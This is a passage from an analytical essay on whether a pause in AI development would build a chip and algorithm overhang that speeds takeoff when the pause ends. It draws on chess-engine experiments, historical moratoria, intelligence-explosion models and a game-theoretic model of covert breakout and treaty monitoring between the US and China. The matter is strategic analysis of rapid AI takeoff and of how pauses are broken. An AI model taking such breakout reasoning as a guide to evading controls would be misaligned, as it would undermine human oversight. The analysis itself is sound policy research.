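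A reader of AI Impacts raised a more direct objection. The reader argued that for many technologies the bottleneck is research into the technology itself, so stopping that research leaves nothing to catch up with. The bottleneck for AI might instead be compute, which will keep getting cheaper whether or not frontier work continues. Heninger's data give this some support, since land speed is the case in which a better input mattered most and the only one that shows catch-up growth.

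The comparison has limits in both directions. Fast cars account for almost none of the demand for jet engines, whereas AI developers are among the largest buyers of AI chips, so a pause in AI would slow chip progress more than a pause in fast cars would slow jet engine progress. But far more money is available to put better chips to use than was available to put jet engines in cars.

The longest dispute was about warships. A participant in the discussion on LessWrong proposed the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 as a case of a pause followed by a jump. The main naval powers agreed to stop building new battleship fleets, and the treaty system lapsed in 1936. The United States entered the Second World War with seven full-sized aircraft carriers and one small escort carrier. By 1945 it had built 27 more full-sized carriers and over a hundred escort carriers. Counting an escort carrier as 30%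 of a full-sized one, the new ships equaled 8.4 times the pre-war fleet. Aircraft had improved throughout the treaty years, much as chips would during a pause in AI.

Heninger found total tonnage figures for many navies, which seemed to show an overhang for the United States and perhaps Italy, but not for any other great power. A naval historian persuaded him not to trust the data, which mixed warships with support ships and appeared to be wrong by a factor of ten in places. Heninger also argued that the size of a navy depends mostly on the international situation. The historian added that the United States built so many carriers because it was at war, and would not have had thirty of them in 1945 if there had been neither the treaty nor the war.

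We think Heninger's argument is stronger. A great power at war builds ships as fast as it can whether or not a treaty held it back before, so we can't infer from the wartime total how much of the growth was catch-up. The case does show how quickly a country can expand production in an emergency, which matters if a conflict causes an AI slowdown to collapse. Even the participant who proposed the case expected that a paused world would always be behind an unpaused one, though he thought the years just after the pause would be unusually eventful.

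### Moving software and hardware through time

Computer chess experiments give a rough idea of how much each ingredient contributes by itself. *Measuring hardware overhang* describes running Stockfish 8, a strong modern chess program, at ever lower speeds in 10,000 simulated matches to find the slowest computer on which it could still play as well as Garry Kasparov. Kasparov was the world champion who lost to IBM's supercomputer Deep Blue in 1997. Stockfish 8 could match him on a 486 desktop from 1994.

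Better algorithms were therefore worth about ten years of hardware progress, or 100 to 1,000 times more compute. The advantage shrank on even older machines, which were too slow for any program to play well. A follow-up, *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, puts the same program at a rating of about 3,000 on a typical 1997 computer, above Kasparov's 2,850.

This is what a large algorithmic overhang would look like if it arrived all at once. It probably exaggerates how much overhang a slowdown could build up, since nobody in 1994 had the program, and its developers could test it on the faster computers of later years. The gain also seems to be smaller for language models. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that a decade of better methods may have reduced the compute needed by only about 20-fold at very small scales, less than the 32-fold gain expected from Moore's law over the same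 time.

The reverse experiment, running an old program on new hardware, is closer to what happens when a research ban ends. In *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, Stockfish 3 from 2013 needs about 32 times the compute to match Stockfish 13 from 2021. Over those eight years, good home computers became about eight times faster at running the program. That speedup closes 30% to 50% of the gap in playing strength between the two versions, depending on the rating list used. The experiment covers only fast games.

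That range is close to the 45% in the research-ban example, though this is partly luck, because chess ratings and effective compute measure different things. Still, a third to a half seems a reasonable first guess for how much of the lost progress would be recovered soon after a research ban. A language model would take longer to recover than a chess program, because it has to be trained again, while a chess program plays better as soon as it moves to a faster computer.

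Applying a stock of newer methods can produce a quick gain that levels off until more compute is available. In 2022, an AI researcher rebuilt a 1989 neural network that read handwritten digits. He kept the amount of training data the same and added techniques invented since then, which cut the number of misread digits from 82 to 32 out of 2,007. He then ran out of easy improvements and concluded that going much further would have taken a bigger model and a bigger computer.

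The most useful evidence would come from an AI developer that was short of chips for years and then suddenly had plenty. China is the obvious place to look. *China's AI shifts to software-hardware synergized iteration* (Chi and Xu, 2026) reports that the founder of the Chinese developer MiniMax called limited computing power the biggest constraint on its new M4 model. His team responded by redesigning the system, and he said its overall efficiency rose 55-fold in two months. That figure covers one company's system and includes changes in how it uses hardware, so it isn't comparable with the yearly estimates of algorithmic progress. But it suggests that a shortage can lead developers to find savings they could later apply to a larger supply of chips.

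The supply hasn't come. *Jensen Huang is back* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026) reports that new American rules will further restrict Chinese access to advanced chips and to data centres abroad, and that Tencent and Alibaba are warning of delays. If the restrictions ever end, it will be worth watching how fast Chinese models improve. That speed would probably overstate the jump after a worldwide slowdown, though, because Chinese developers could copy what others had already learned at larger scales.

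### What the rarity of sudden progress can tell us

Large jumps are rare in technology generally. In 2025, Google DeepMind reviewed the evidence to support an assumption behind its safety plans, that AI capabilities won't make large discontinuous jumps. The review relied partly on a historical search for extremely rapid progress on measures that people were trying hard to improve. The search found several cases in which more than a century of progress at the old rate happened at once, but they were uncommon enough that Google DeepMind put the base rate for AI fairly low.

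Their explanation is that when thousands of people work on a technology, they divide it into many smaller problems. A breakthrough on one usually leaves the others as bottlenecks. Where several approaches can replace each other, their separate successes and failures tend to average out.

The review's data on AI support the same conclusion. Researchers have predicted combined scores on broad benchmarks to within about 20 percentage points when extrapolating over a tenfold increase in compute. Sudden leaps on single tasks, from guessing to near-perfect answers, are rare. The two clearest examples involved models trained with roughly ten or more times the compute of their predecessors.

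This is weak evidence against a jump after a slowdown, because DeepMind assumes only that capabilities rise smoothly as compute, data and research effort rise. It explicitly allows for rapid change over time if those inputs surge. Such surges are rare in the historical record because companies in unrestricted development take up new chips and methods as they appear, but suddenly ending a cap would cause one.

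If anything, a smooth trend makes the catch-up model more plausible for the hardware part of the gap, because a developer that trains with 6.25 times the compute should improve about as much as the trend predicts. It also makes the result easier to anticipate, since a 6.25-fold increase is within the tenfold range over which those benchmark forecasts held up. A 56-fold increase is well outside that range.

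## Work out how much faster takeoff would be

A stock of unused chips lets developers train a bigger model when a slowdown ends. If AI systems are doing most of the research by then, the chips can also run more of these automated researchers and their experiments. This would make takeoff faster, which is a separate concern from a jump in the first model trained after the slowdown.

### From extra chips to extra speed

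Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, gives a simple formula for a developer whose own models help with its research:

research speed = (ability of the models doing the research) × (research compute)^ε

The exponent ε is the research elasticity. If it were 1, twice the compute would make research twice as fast. Economists usually expect a value below 1, because researchers working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work. Gan uses 0.5, so a developer needs four times the compute to go twice as fast. The models also improve during takeoff. In Gan's scenario, the models at the end of an 18-month takeoff do research ten times as fast as those at the start would on the same chips.

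With k times as much compute, every stage of takeoff, and so the whole takeoff, is k^ε times as fast. Only compute used for capabilities research counts. In the scenario, half of the developer's compute goes to capabilities research. Moving the other half over from customers and safety work would double the compute for capabilities research and make takeoff 2^0.5, or about 1.4, times as fast, with no new chips.

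Developers don't have to use extra compute this way. Gan assumes that compute quadruples each year, so a developer that starts a year late can repeat the original schedule with an eighth of its compute instead of half. An overhang makes a faster takeoff possible, but it would happen only if competition or carelessness led developers to use the extra compute to go faster.

Nobody has measured ε directly, but we can roughly check it using spending shares. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026) points out that if a company spends its research budget efficiently, the elasticity of research effort to any input equals that input's share of spending. The paper cites an estimate that salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. If compute accounts for most of the rest, its elasticity is around two-thirds.

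Duplicated work would lower that figure. Replacing human researchers with AI systems would raise it, because compute would then be used for the thinking as well as the experiments. This shift has begun. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for running coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. Values of 0.5 to 0.7 therefore seem reasonable, though the public data can't rule out values somewhat outside it.

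### The "dry tinder" calculation

Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* (July 2026) gives the most striking estimates. Plan A is a deal between the United States and China, proposed by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, that would pause software progress just before takeoff while the supply of chips kept growing. Forethought compares the chips to flammable building material piled up in the path of a fire.

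According to the essay, the AI Futures Project estimates that ten times the compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. Under the plan, compute grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. If the deal collapsed in 2033, takeoff would be 5 × 5 = 25 times faster than without the deal, so an explosion that would have taken a year would take two weeks. If it collapsed in 2040, takeoff would be 5^4, or about 600, times faster, and the same explosion would take less than a day.

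A fivefold gain from a tenfold increase corresponds to an elasticity of log 5 / log 10, or about 0.7. The next table compares this with Gan's 0.5 and includes the 6.25-fold hardware growth from the two-year slowdown example.

| Growth in compute | Speed-up at 0.7 | A 12-month takeoff then lasts | Speed-up at 0.5 | A 12-month takeoff then lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.25-fold | 3.6 | 3.3 months | 2.5 | 4.8 months |
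| 100-fold | 25 | 15 days | 10 | 5 weeks |
| 10,000-fold | about 600 | 14 hours | 100 | under 4 days |

The choice of elasticity makes little difference for a short slowdown but changes the answer sixfold for the longest one. The bottom row is also the least reliable, because it assumes that the exponent stays the same over four orders of magnitude, far beyond anything a laboratory has tried. Some experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones, and extra chips do little to shorten that wait. A takeoff lasting hours is better read as a sign that the formula no longer holds than as a forecast.

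The growth rate of compute matters as much as the elasticity. Forethought's figure of 100-fold growth by 2033 comes from the AI Futures Project's assumption that compute grows fivefold a year from 2030. At the 2.5-fold annual growth that Epoch AI estimates for recent chip sales, compute would grow about 16-fold in three years. Takeoff would then be 6.8 times faster instead of 25 times at an elasticity of 0.7, and 4 times faster instead of 10 times at 0.5.

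Two corrections reduce the effect of the two-year slowdown. The first is that a year-long takeoff benefits from chips delivered during the year, most of which would arrive too late to help a faster takeoff. If compute keeps growing 2.5-fold a year during takeoff, the 12-month takeoff shrinks to about 4.2 months at an elasticity of 0.7 and 5.5 months at 0.5, rather than 3.3 and 4.8 months.

The 6.25-fold figure also assumes that the slowdown delays the start of takeoff by two years. This fits a pause just before takeoff, as in Plan A. In the earlier example of a research ban, developers recover part of the lost time and end up 1.1 years late. If takeoff starts after that, they have about 2.7 times (2.5^1.1) as many chips as they would have had without the ban, and takeoff runs 2.0 or 1.7 times faster. Developers who had caught up completely before takeoff would start it with no extra chips.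 So the more lost time developers recover in a jump, the less extra speed is left for takeoff, unless the jump itself starts takeoff.

Unlike stored chips, stored methods let a developer skip part of takeoff. Suppose they immediately took a developer 30% of the way through (an invented figure). In Gan's scenario the early stages are the slowest, so with a fixed supply of chips this would cut takeoff time by about 55%. Under Plan A, companies would publish new algorithms and an international body would forbid the dangerous ones, so anyone who broke the deal would have a list of forbidden algorithms to choose from.

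Forethought adds that the number of companies and countries with enough chips for a fast takeoff would also grow. The AI Futures Project takes the objection seriously, and its *Additional Research for Plan A* calls for detailed scenarios of a version of the plan that mainly limits compute instead of algorithms.

### Could experiments use up the chips?

All of this assumes that a fast takeoff is possible. The main reason to doubt it is that AI research needs experiments as well as ideas. If millions of automated researchers have to share a fixed supply of chips, most of them could be left waiting to test their ideas. A software-driven intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI software faster and faster on the same chips, would then stall.

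Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, frame the dispute in terms of the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily more thinking can replace experiments. It differs from the research elasticity. If σ is above 1, researchers can make up for scarce compute by designing experiments better and choosing them more carefully. If σ is below 1, the supply of compute caps research effort, however many researchers there are.

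In Whitfill and Wu's model, the rate at which algorithms improve is proportional to A^φ × F^λ, where A is the quality of existing algorithms, F is research effort, λ allows for duplicated work, and φ captures whether earlier discoveries make later ones easier or harder. When σ is above 1, an explosion requires φ + λ > 1, which earlier studies of research productivity leave open. When σ is below 1, it requires φ > 1. But if φ were above 1, a fixed team of humans would produce explosive progress without AI, which Whitfill and Wu consider implausible.

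One estimate of σ uses 27 annual observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over that period, and the estimate is based on how strongly companies responded by using more compute per employee. The result was 2.58, which means that compute and researchers substitute for each other easily.

They then changed one assumption, measuring the input as the number of experiments near frontier scale, because useful experiments may have to grow along with the models they are meant to improve. Frontier models grew so fast that the price of one such experiment rose faster than wages. On this measure the estimate was −0.10. The theory doesn't allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

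Neither estimate deserves much weight. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute in most years, so they set it at a third of training compute for every company in every year, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption makes the number of frontier-scale experiments constant, and they acknowledge that the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result. Epoch AI, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, estimates that OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 was about 90% experiments and 10% final training runs, a ratio of nine to one where Whitfill and Wu assumed one to three. Different definitions may explain part of the gap. An error that was the same every year would not affect σ, but a change in the true ratio over the decade would.

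A compute bottleneck slows takeoff in general, but it also makes the extra chips from an overhang more important, because more compute raises the limit on research effort. Suppose that scarce chips would have stretched takeoff over ten years. At an elasticity of 0.7, 100 times the compute gives a 25-fold speed-up, which would cut those ten years to less than five months. Forethought makes the same point, arguing that accumulated chips can create an explosion that bottlenecks would normally prevent.

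If experiments have to match the size of frontier models, though, the same chips can't fully support both a jump in model size and faster research. With six times the chips, a developer can run six times as many experiments on models of the present size. If it also makes its main models six times as large, it can run only as many frontier-scale experiments as before.

### Newer estimates of whether progress sustains itself

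Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* estimates about a 60% chance that software progress would accelerate after AI takes over AI research. The estimate depends on how many times software quality doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. If that number is above one, each doubling of software quality comes faster than the last. The median estimate is 1.2, within a range from 0.4 to 3.6. Its guess is that software could become a million to 10^16 times more efficient before reaching its limits.

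Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* that an explosion requires AI systems to become able to do a larger share of research tasks and each chip to produce more research on the tasks they can already do. If only output per chip improves, the tasks that humans still have to do limit the pace of research. As AI systems take on more tasks, the same chips have to cover more work, so output per chip has to rise too.

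Using data on recent AI progress, Tadepalli estimates a return of 3.45 for the range of tasks (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for output per chip (0.45 to 2.52). Both must exceed 1 for an explosion, which occurred in 49% of simulations. The greatest uncertainty is how fast algorithmic efficiency improves. Explosions occurred in none of the fifth of simulations where it improved slowest, and in 85% of the fifth where it improved fastest.

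These simulations hold compute fixed and leave out the need for experiments. Including that bottleneck would probably lower the 49% figure. Neither condition depends on the number of chips, so in this model more chips speed up research but don't determine whether progress keeps accelerating. This is consistent with the ten-year example above, in which extra chips produce a very fast takeoff without a self-sustaining loop.

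Cunningham and colleagues look for signs of acceleration in current data. They calculate that progress would sustain itself if each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, made AI research at least 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. Anthropic's staff reported that AI had made them about four times as productive, or roughly 9% more productive per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, but they also think the gain per point is rising.

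The 15% threshold assumes that algorithmic efficiency triples each year. If it instead improves tenfold each year, which is Epoch AI's best guess, and everything else stays the same, the threshold falls to about 7%, so 9% is enough to exceed it. Research inputs may have grown faster than the calculation assumes, which would raise the threshold. The result therefore gives little reassurance that an explosion is far off. Both this calculation and Tadepalli's depend on the rate of algorithmic progress, which is unknown.

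Training can be a bottleneck too if the best algorithms need scale, as Gundlach and colleagues found. Cunningham and colleagues consider an extreme case in which capability equals training compute multiplied by the smaller of two numbers, algorithmic quality and training compute. Suppose the two start equal, and during a two-year cap on training compute, algorithmic quality improves ninefold and the available chips grow 6.25-fold. Capability doesn't improve during the cap because training compute stays fixed. When the cap ends, capability rises about 39-fold (6.25 × 6.25), compared with 6.25-fold if the new algorithms had already worked at the old scale.

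Real algorithms are unlikely to depend that heavily on scale. Cunningham and colleagues also suggest that researchers may have found methods suited to large scales because they knew larger runs were coming. That supports Barnett's idea that a cap would push researchers towards methods for smaller models.

The AI Futures Project combines several of these effects in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025). In its model, AI first automates coding, then research taste (the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them), and finally improves itself beyond the best humans. Simulated outcomes range from a takeoff of a few months to one that stalls until more compute arrives. With one forecaster's settings, the model gave a 26% chance of going from automated coding to superintelligence within a year and 43% within three years. The forecaster raised these to 30% and 60%, partly because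 developers with vast amounts of AI labour could move to research that needs fewer experiments.

### A gradual or a sudden start

Most of the estimates so far start from the point where AI can do a large part of AI research. How AI reaches that point affects how much hardware is unused at the time.

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, has argued that takeoff is likely to be gradual. Before anyone builds an AI that transforms the economy, someone will probably build a slightly worse one that is also very valuable. Companies would buy chips for the weaker system and use it in research, leaving less of an overhang for its successor to exploit.

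Tom Davidson quantified this kind of scenario in a 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. He estimated how long it would take to get from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, to AI that could automate all of them. This period starts earlier than takeoff as defined here, because AI that can do a fifth of all tasks may still be well short of human-level research.

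His best guess was that training the stronger AI would take four orders of magnitude (10,000 times) more effective compute, though he found anything from one to eight orders plausible. Human investment alone might close this gap in about eight years. A fuller model of investment, with more bottlenecks, lengthened the estimate to 12 years, and including AI's own contribution to research and the economy shortened it to five. When he varied all the inputs, the median was 2.9 years, with a 10% chance of less than 0.8 years and a 10% chance of more than 12.5.

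The size of the gap indicates how far an overhang could take developers. Hardware growth of 6.25-fold is 0.8 orders of magnitude, a fifth of Davidson's central estimate of the gap. Hardware and methods together give a 56-fold increase, or 1.75 orders of magnitude, which is a little under half of that estimate. If the real gap is only one order of magnitude, hardware alone covers most of it, and hardware and methods together cover all of it. A two-year overhang would then take AI from doing a fifth of cognitive work to doing nearly all of it in one or two training runs.

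Even without a slowdown, most of Davidson's takeoffs that lasted less than a year involved a small gap and a largest training run that used only a small share of the world's AI chips. A developer could cross the gap quickly by using a larger share. A cap on the size of training runs would also shrink the largest run's share as the world's supply of chips grew.

Inputs to AI development have grown much faster than Davidson expected. *Takeoff Speeds Update* reran his model with effective compute growing about 12-fold a year instead of 2.5-fold, and the estimate for full automation moved from 2040 to around 2030. In the rerun, superintelligence follows within one or two years. Davidson's model leaves out data shortages and delays in putting AI to use. It also assumes that capabilities improve continuously with research, so it can't be used to estimate how likely a sudden start to takeoff is.

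If automation is gradual, extra chips help much less early on. In Tadepalli's model, a developer with unlimited chips could do at most about 6 times as much research as its human staff alone when half of the tasks are automated and humans do the rest, and about 370 times as much when 90% are automated. If a slowdown ended while humans still did half the work, the chips stockpiled during it would be of limited use until more tasks were automated. The worst time to end it would be just before full automation, when those chips could speed up research far more.

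If takeoff started suddenly, it would skip the early stages. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* gives the example of a single key insight that takes AI from mere pattern matching to real intelligence. As in Muehlhauser and Bostrom's scenario, hardware accumulates until someone has the insight, even if nobody has deliberately slowed anything down.

A single insight could exploit all the existing hardware only if it ran well on chips designed for today's networks and reached full strength without long new training runs. The Transformer, the most important recent example, took few resources to invent, but developers had to build much larger clusters to get most of its benefit. If a comparable discovery came after a long cap, those clusters would already exist. Training would still take months, but developers perhaps wouldn't have to spend years building hardware first.

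### Limited by chips or by ideas

People who agree about all these mechanisms can still disagree about what limits AI now. If chips are the limit, slowing their production postpones takeoff without creating an overhang. If ideas are the limit, the chips needed for takeoff may already exist, and stopping research while chip factories keep running makes the eventual takeoff faster. Freezing both research and chip production would leave takeoff's speed unchanged, because developers would resume with the same chips and methods.

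The main limit on AI progress will probably change during takeoff. Today, good ideas come from a small number of people, and companies can't quickly hire many more. Once AI systems can do that work, companies can add researchers by adding chips, and experiments become the bottleneck. For this reason, further gains in automated coding matter less and less in the AI Futures Project's model.

An overhang would add relatively little danger to the model's fastest takeoffs, since a three-month takeoff is already very short. These takeoffs usually happen because research taste improves fast enough to make each doubling of capability quicker than the last, without extra compute or better coding. Extra chips matter most in the middle cases, where AI can do the research but a shortage of chips would otherwise have spread takeoff over several years.

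| Assumption | Effect on the overhang | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Research elasticity is about 0.7 | 6.25 times the chips make takeoff 3.6 times faster | AI Futures Project, as reported by Forethought |
| Research elasticity is 0.5 | The same chips make it 2.5 times faster | Gan |
| More thinking can replace experiments | An explosion may happen on existing chips, and extra ones shorten it | Whitfill and Wu's first estimate |
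| Experiments must keep pace with frontier models | Takeoff is slow by default, and extra chips speed it up if models stay the same size | Whitfill and Wu's second estimate |
| The best algorithms need larger training runs | Methods wait for chips, and both take effect together | Gundlach and colleagues; Cunningham and colleagues explore an extreme case |
| Automation is gradual | Developers use much of the hardware before takeoff, unless a cap stops them | Christiano; Davidson |
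| One insight starts takeoff | All suitable hardware becomes useful at once, and any delay adds to it | Muehlhauser and Bostrom describe a version of it |
| Research taste alone can drive takeoff | Extra chips speed up a takeoff that would have been fast anyway | AI Futures Project, for its fastest cases |

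## Judge how the slowdown is likely to end

Chips and methods stored up during a slowdown speed up takeoff only if somebody can use them quickly, and that depends on how the slowdown ends. Governments might lift the limits in stages, as planned. The limits might lapse suddenly because a treaty expires or one side withdraws. One party might break them in secret, or a rival that never accepted them might overtake those that did.

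A gradual ending does the least harm, because the rules limit how fast developers can use their stock of idle chips and unused methods. In the earlier example of a ceiling that rises fivefold a year, progress is only about a third faster than normal. A sudden lapse frees the whole stock at once, usually among parties that have just stopped trusting each other, so each has a reason to move its chips into capabilities research. A secret breach frees only what the cheat can hide, but its discovery can cause a sudden lapse. If a rival overtakes those who stopped, only they still have a stock to release, because the rival has been using its own chips and methods all along.

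### How earlier moratoria ended

In 1974 a group of leading American biologists asked their colleagues to stop some experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. The next year a conference at Asilomar in California replaced the moratorium with safety rules that were stricter for riskier experiments. The United States government issued formal guidelines in 1976 and later relaxed them. The pause ended gradually, and because it lasted less than a year, an overhang had little time to build up.

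The American pause on gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more contagious or more deadly, lasted longer. The government stopped funding some of this work in 2014 and allowed it again in 2017. Laboratory tools had improved in the meantime, but researchers could not all rush to use them because each project had to be reviewed and approved first.

Other moratoria never ended. Many countries banned human reproductive cloning after scientists cloned Dolly the sheep in the 1990s, and those bans have no expiry date. Animal cloning kept improving, and Chinese researchers had cloned monkeys by 2018. Methods have therefore accumulated that nobody is known to have used on people, and they have done no harm for decades. A pause can also become permanent by accident. Germany announced a three-month moratorium on nuclear power after the Fukushima disaster in 2011, and eventually closed all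 its reactors.

Restrictions on editing the genes of human embryos held less well. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that twins had been born from embryos he had edited, and a Chinese court later sent him to prison. A small team could break the rules in secret because the method was cheap. Frontier AI still costs far more, but better algorithms and cheaper chips are lowering its cost.

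The 1958 moratorium on nuclear testing, which people often cite as a temporary pause that became law, collapsed before there was a treaty. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing in 1958, but the Soviet Union resumed in September 1961 and carried out more than fifty tests by the end of the year. In 1962 the nuclear powers conducted 178 tests, the most in any year, compared with 116 in 1958. The three countries signed a treaty in 1963 that banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water.

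This looks like a burst of catch-up testing after a sudden lapse, since weapons designers had kept working through the moratorium. But 1961 was also the year of the Berlin crisis, and the two superpowers might have tested more anyway. The naval-treaty case has the same problem. Rivals tend to abandon limits when relations are worst, so it is hard to separate the effects of the stock and the crisis. For someone planning an AI slowdown, it matters more that the two coincide than which one caused the burst, because a sudden lapse would probably come when everyone had reasons to hurry.

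New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, is a more recent example. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, it took effect in February 2011 for ten years, with an option to extend it for five more, and the two countries had no long-term replacement ready. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, leaving what the Atlantic Council (2026) calls a "hollow shell" until the treaty expired in February 2026.

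Both countries keep warheads in storage that they could load onto existing missiles and bombers, much as developers could move idle chips into research. *Nuclear Weapons Without Limits* (Knox, 2026) estimates that without limits, they could field hundreds more weapons within weeks and double their deployed forces within a few years. The end of the treaty allows this build-up but doesn't cause it.

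An accusation of cheating, true or not, may be enough to end even a long-standing moratorium. American officials have alleged that China carried out a secret nuclear test in 2020, and President Trump has threatened to resume American testing "on an equal basis", according to the Arms Control Association's *Multilateral Arms Control after New START*.

These are famous cases, so we can't use them to estimate how often each ending happens. But they suggest that moratoria end gently when the people who stopped also control the restart and have little to gain from being first. An AI slowdown between the United States and China would meet neither condition.

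### A rival that never stopped

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) models a leading country and a follower six months behind. The leader halts at the start of takeoff, but the follower keeps advancing through its own research and through diffusion, Gan's term for copying the leader's methods.

Suppose the gap in capability is G when the leader halts. Each month the follower's own research closes a fixed amount, a, and copying closes a fixed fraction, δ, of whatever gap remains. The catch-up time is then

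T = ln(1 + u) / δ, where u = δG / a

The ratio u compares the speed of copying with the speed of the follower's own research at the moment of the halt. If copying is 3.9 times as fast and closes about 13% of the gap each month, T is ln(4.9) / 0.13, or roughly 12 months. That is twice the follower's six-month lag, because the follower has less left to copy as the gap closes. Copying supplies about 80% of the follower's speed at first, so the follower slows to about 60% of its original speed when half the gap is closed, and to about 20% just before it draws level.

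Gan's full version lets compute grow and puts the initial share of copying at 81%. Nobody has measured that share. Gan calculated how much copying would make two of the AI Futures Project's judgments consistent, the six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time. In the simple version, if the catch-up time stays at 12 months, the share would be 94% with a four-month lag and 58% with an eight-month lag.

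A leader that slows down can stay ahead for much longer than one that stops. In Gan's example, the leader keeps its lead indefinitely if it spends about 0.9% of its compute on capabilities research, compared with 50% at full speed. If it spends 0.5%, the follower overtakes it after about 20 months. These figures depend on the follower being very weak at its own research, progressing at the pace the leader would achieve with 1.7% of its compute.

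A country that stops keeps its data centres, unlike a company that stops alone, so it builds up its own stock of compute. On Gan's assumptions, after a year's halt the leader would have four times as much compute as when it stopped and could do research twice as fast.

A leader that pauses for too long and is overtaken can still win the race by using the compute it has accumulated. In one of Gan's simulations, the leader halts for 36 months and the follower passes it after 12. The leader then restarts with its accumulated compute and still reaches AI that surpasses the best human scientists first, in month 39.6. However, the follower might do something irreversible while it is ahead. Ending a pause this way is also dangerous because a government that has fallen behind would use all its spare chips to catch up.

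### A pause that two countries agree on

Gan then supposes that both countries agree to stop capabilities research for 36 months while continuing safety research. The gap between them stays the same, but their stocks of compute keep growing. The later the follower cheats, the more compute it has and the sooner it catches up. Catching up takes 12 months if it cheats at the start of the pause, 8.61 months if it cheats after a year, and 5.74 months if it cheats after two years.

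Whether either country would cheat depends on what it stands to gain. Gan gives each country a payoff of 2.5 if both comply and 1.0 if both race. If one country secretly advances and the other doesn't respond, the cheater gets 3.2 and the other gets 0.6. If inspectors discover the cheating in time, the other country restarts and both get the racing payoff of 1.0.

Cheating stops being worthwhile when the chance of timely discovery reaches 32%, because its expected value is then 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2, or about 2.5, the same as complying. If inspectors make discoveries at an average rate of m per month, the chance of catching a cheat within w months is 1 − e^(−mw). Reaching 32% requires m to be at least 0.383 / w, so halving the time available doubles the discovery rate needed.

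Monitoring also costs money, and Gan sets the cost at 27 × m for each country. Cooperation is worth 1.5 more than racing, so neither country will accept an m above 1.5 / 27, or 0.0556. Both conditions can hold only if w is at least 0.383 / 0.0556, or 6.89 months, which Gan calls the critical window. If there is less time to respond, enough monitoring to deter cheating costs more than the countries gain by cooperating.

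The follower's catch-up time drops below 6.89 months in month 18.9. Until then, both countries can rationally keep the agreement. The next table shows how that date changes under other assumptions.

| Assumption | Catch-up time the agreement needs | Last month in which cooperation is supportable |
|---|---|---|
| Gan's main example | 6.89 months | 18.9 |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 5.44 | 25.5 |
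| Monitoring costs half as much | 3.45 | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | 13.79 | never |
| A country needs two months to restart | 8.89 | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months instead of six | 6.89 | 10.9 |
| The leader would win 55% of control in a race instead of 50% | 8.94 | 10.8 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader and doesn't copy | 6.89 | never |

Matched safety research helps because it makes cooperation safer, and so more valuable, without making a breakout more tempting. The calculation stops applying at 31.8 months, but cooperation doesn't necessarily fail then. By that point, the planned restart is too close for a cheater to catch up first.

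Most of these inputs are invented. Gan acknowledges that there is no evidence to guide the values placed on survival and strategic control, and the cost of monitoring is also illustrative. The main example keeps the leader's window fixed at 12 months, although growing compute would help a cheating leader too. If 12 months of full-speed progress gave a cheating leader a decisive advantage, cooperation could be sustained only until month 12.4.

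The compute assumed for the follower looks too low for China. By the shares given earlier, China has about a seventh of America's AI compute. If research speed rises with the square root of compute, China's research would run at 37% of the American pace, whereas the follower in Gan's model runs at 13%. Gan calculates cases on either side of 37%, and cooperation is supportable until month 8.0 at 27% and until month 2.5 at 42%. National totals are a crude guide to what one project could use, but this correction shortens the agreement a lot.

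Slower growth in compute would lengthen it. Gan effectively assumes that compute grows fourfold a year, whereas recent chip sales have grown 2.5-fold a year. The slower rate would move the date in the main example from month 18.9 to about month 27, by a rough recalculation.

Higher stakes can make an agreement harder to keep. In the takeoff scenario Gan borrows from the AI Futures Project, a race at the start of the pause has an 80% chance of catastrophe. A leader that believed this would rather let a rival cheat than restart the race, so it could not credibly threaten to race in response. By month 6.1, safety research has reduced the danger of racing enough for the threat to work, but by month 10.4 the shrinking window ends cooperation again.

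Growing compute shortens the time to respond in every variant that has any to begin with. This result is more robust than the dates, which should not be read as forecasts of how long a treaty would last. By shortening the response time, the growth that builds the overhang also makes the agreement more likely to fail. If both countries froze their compute during the pause, catch-up time would stop falling.

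### How likely is a breakdown?

The most useful published estimates come from two designers of Plan A, the American-Chinese deal proposed in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*. Under the plan, the two countries delay superintelligence until 2040, and the final five years are a pause. One designer estimates about a 50% chance that an international slowdown breaks down or degrades seriously within its first ten years. Another estimates about a 20% chance that a covert project overtakes the participants, or comes close enough to force them to act.

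These estimates are judgments that outsiders can't easily check, but the people making them recommend the plan, so they have little reason to exaggerate its risks. The two outcomes may overlap, since the discovery of a covert project could cause a breakdown. Depending on how much they overlap, the chance that at least one happens within ten years is between 50% and 70%.

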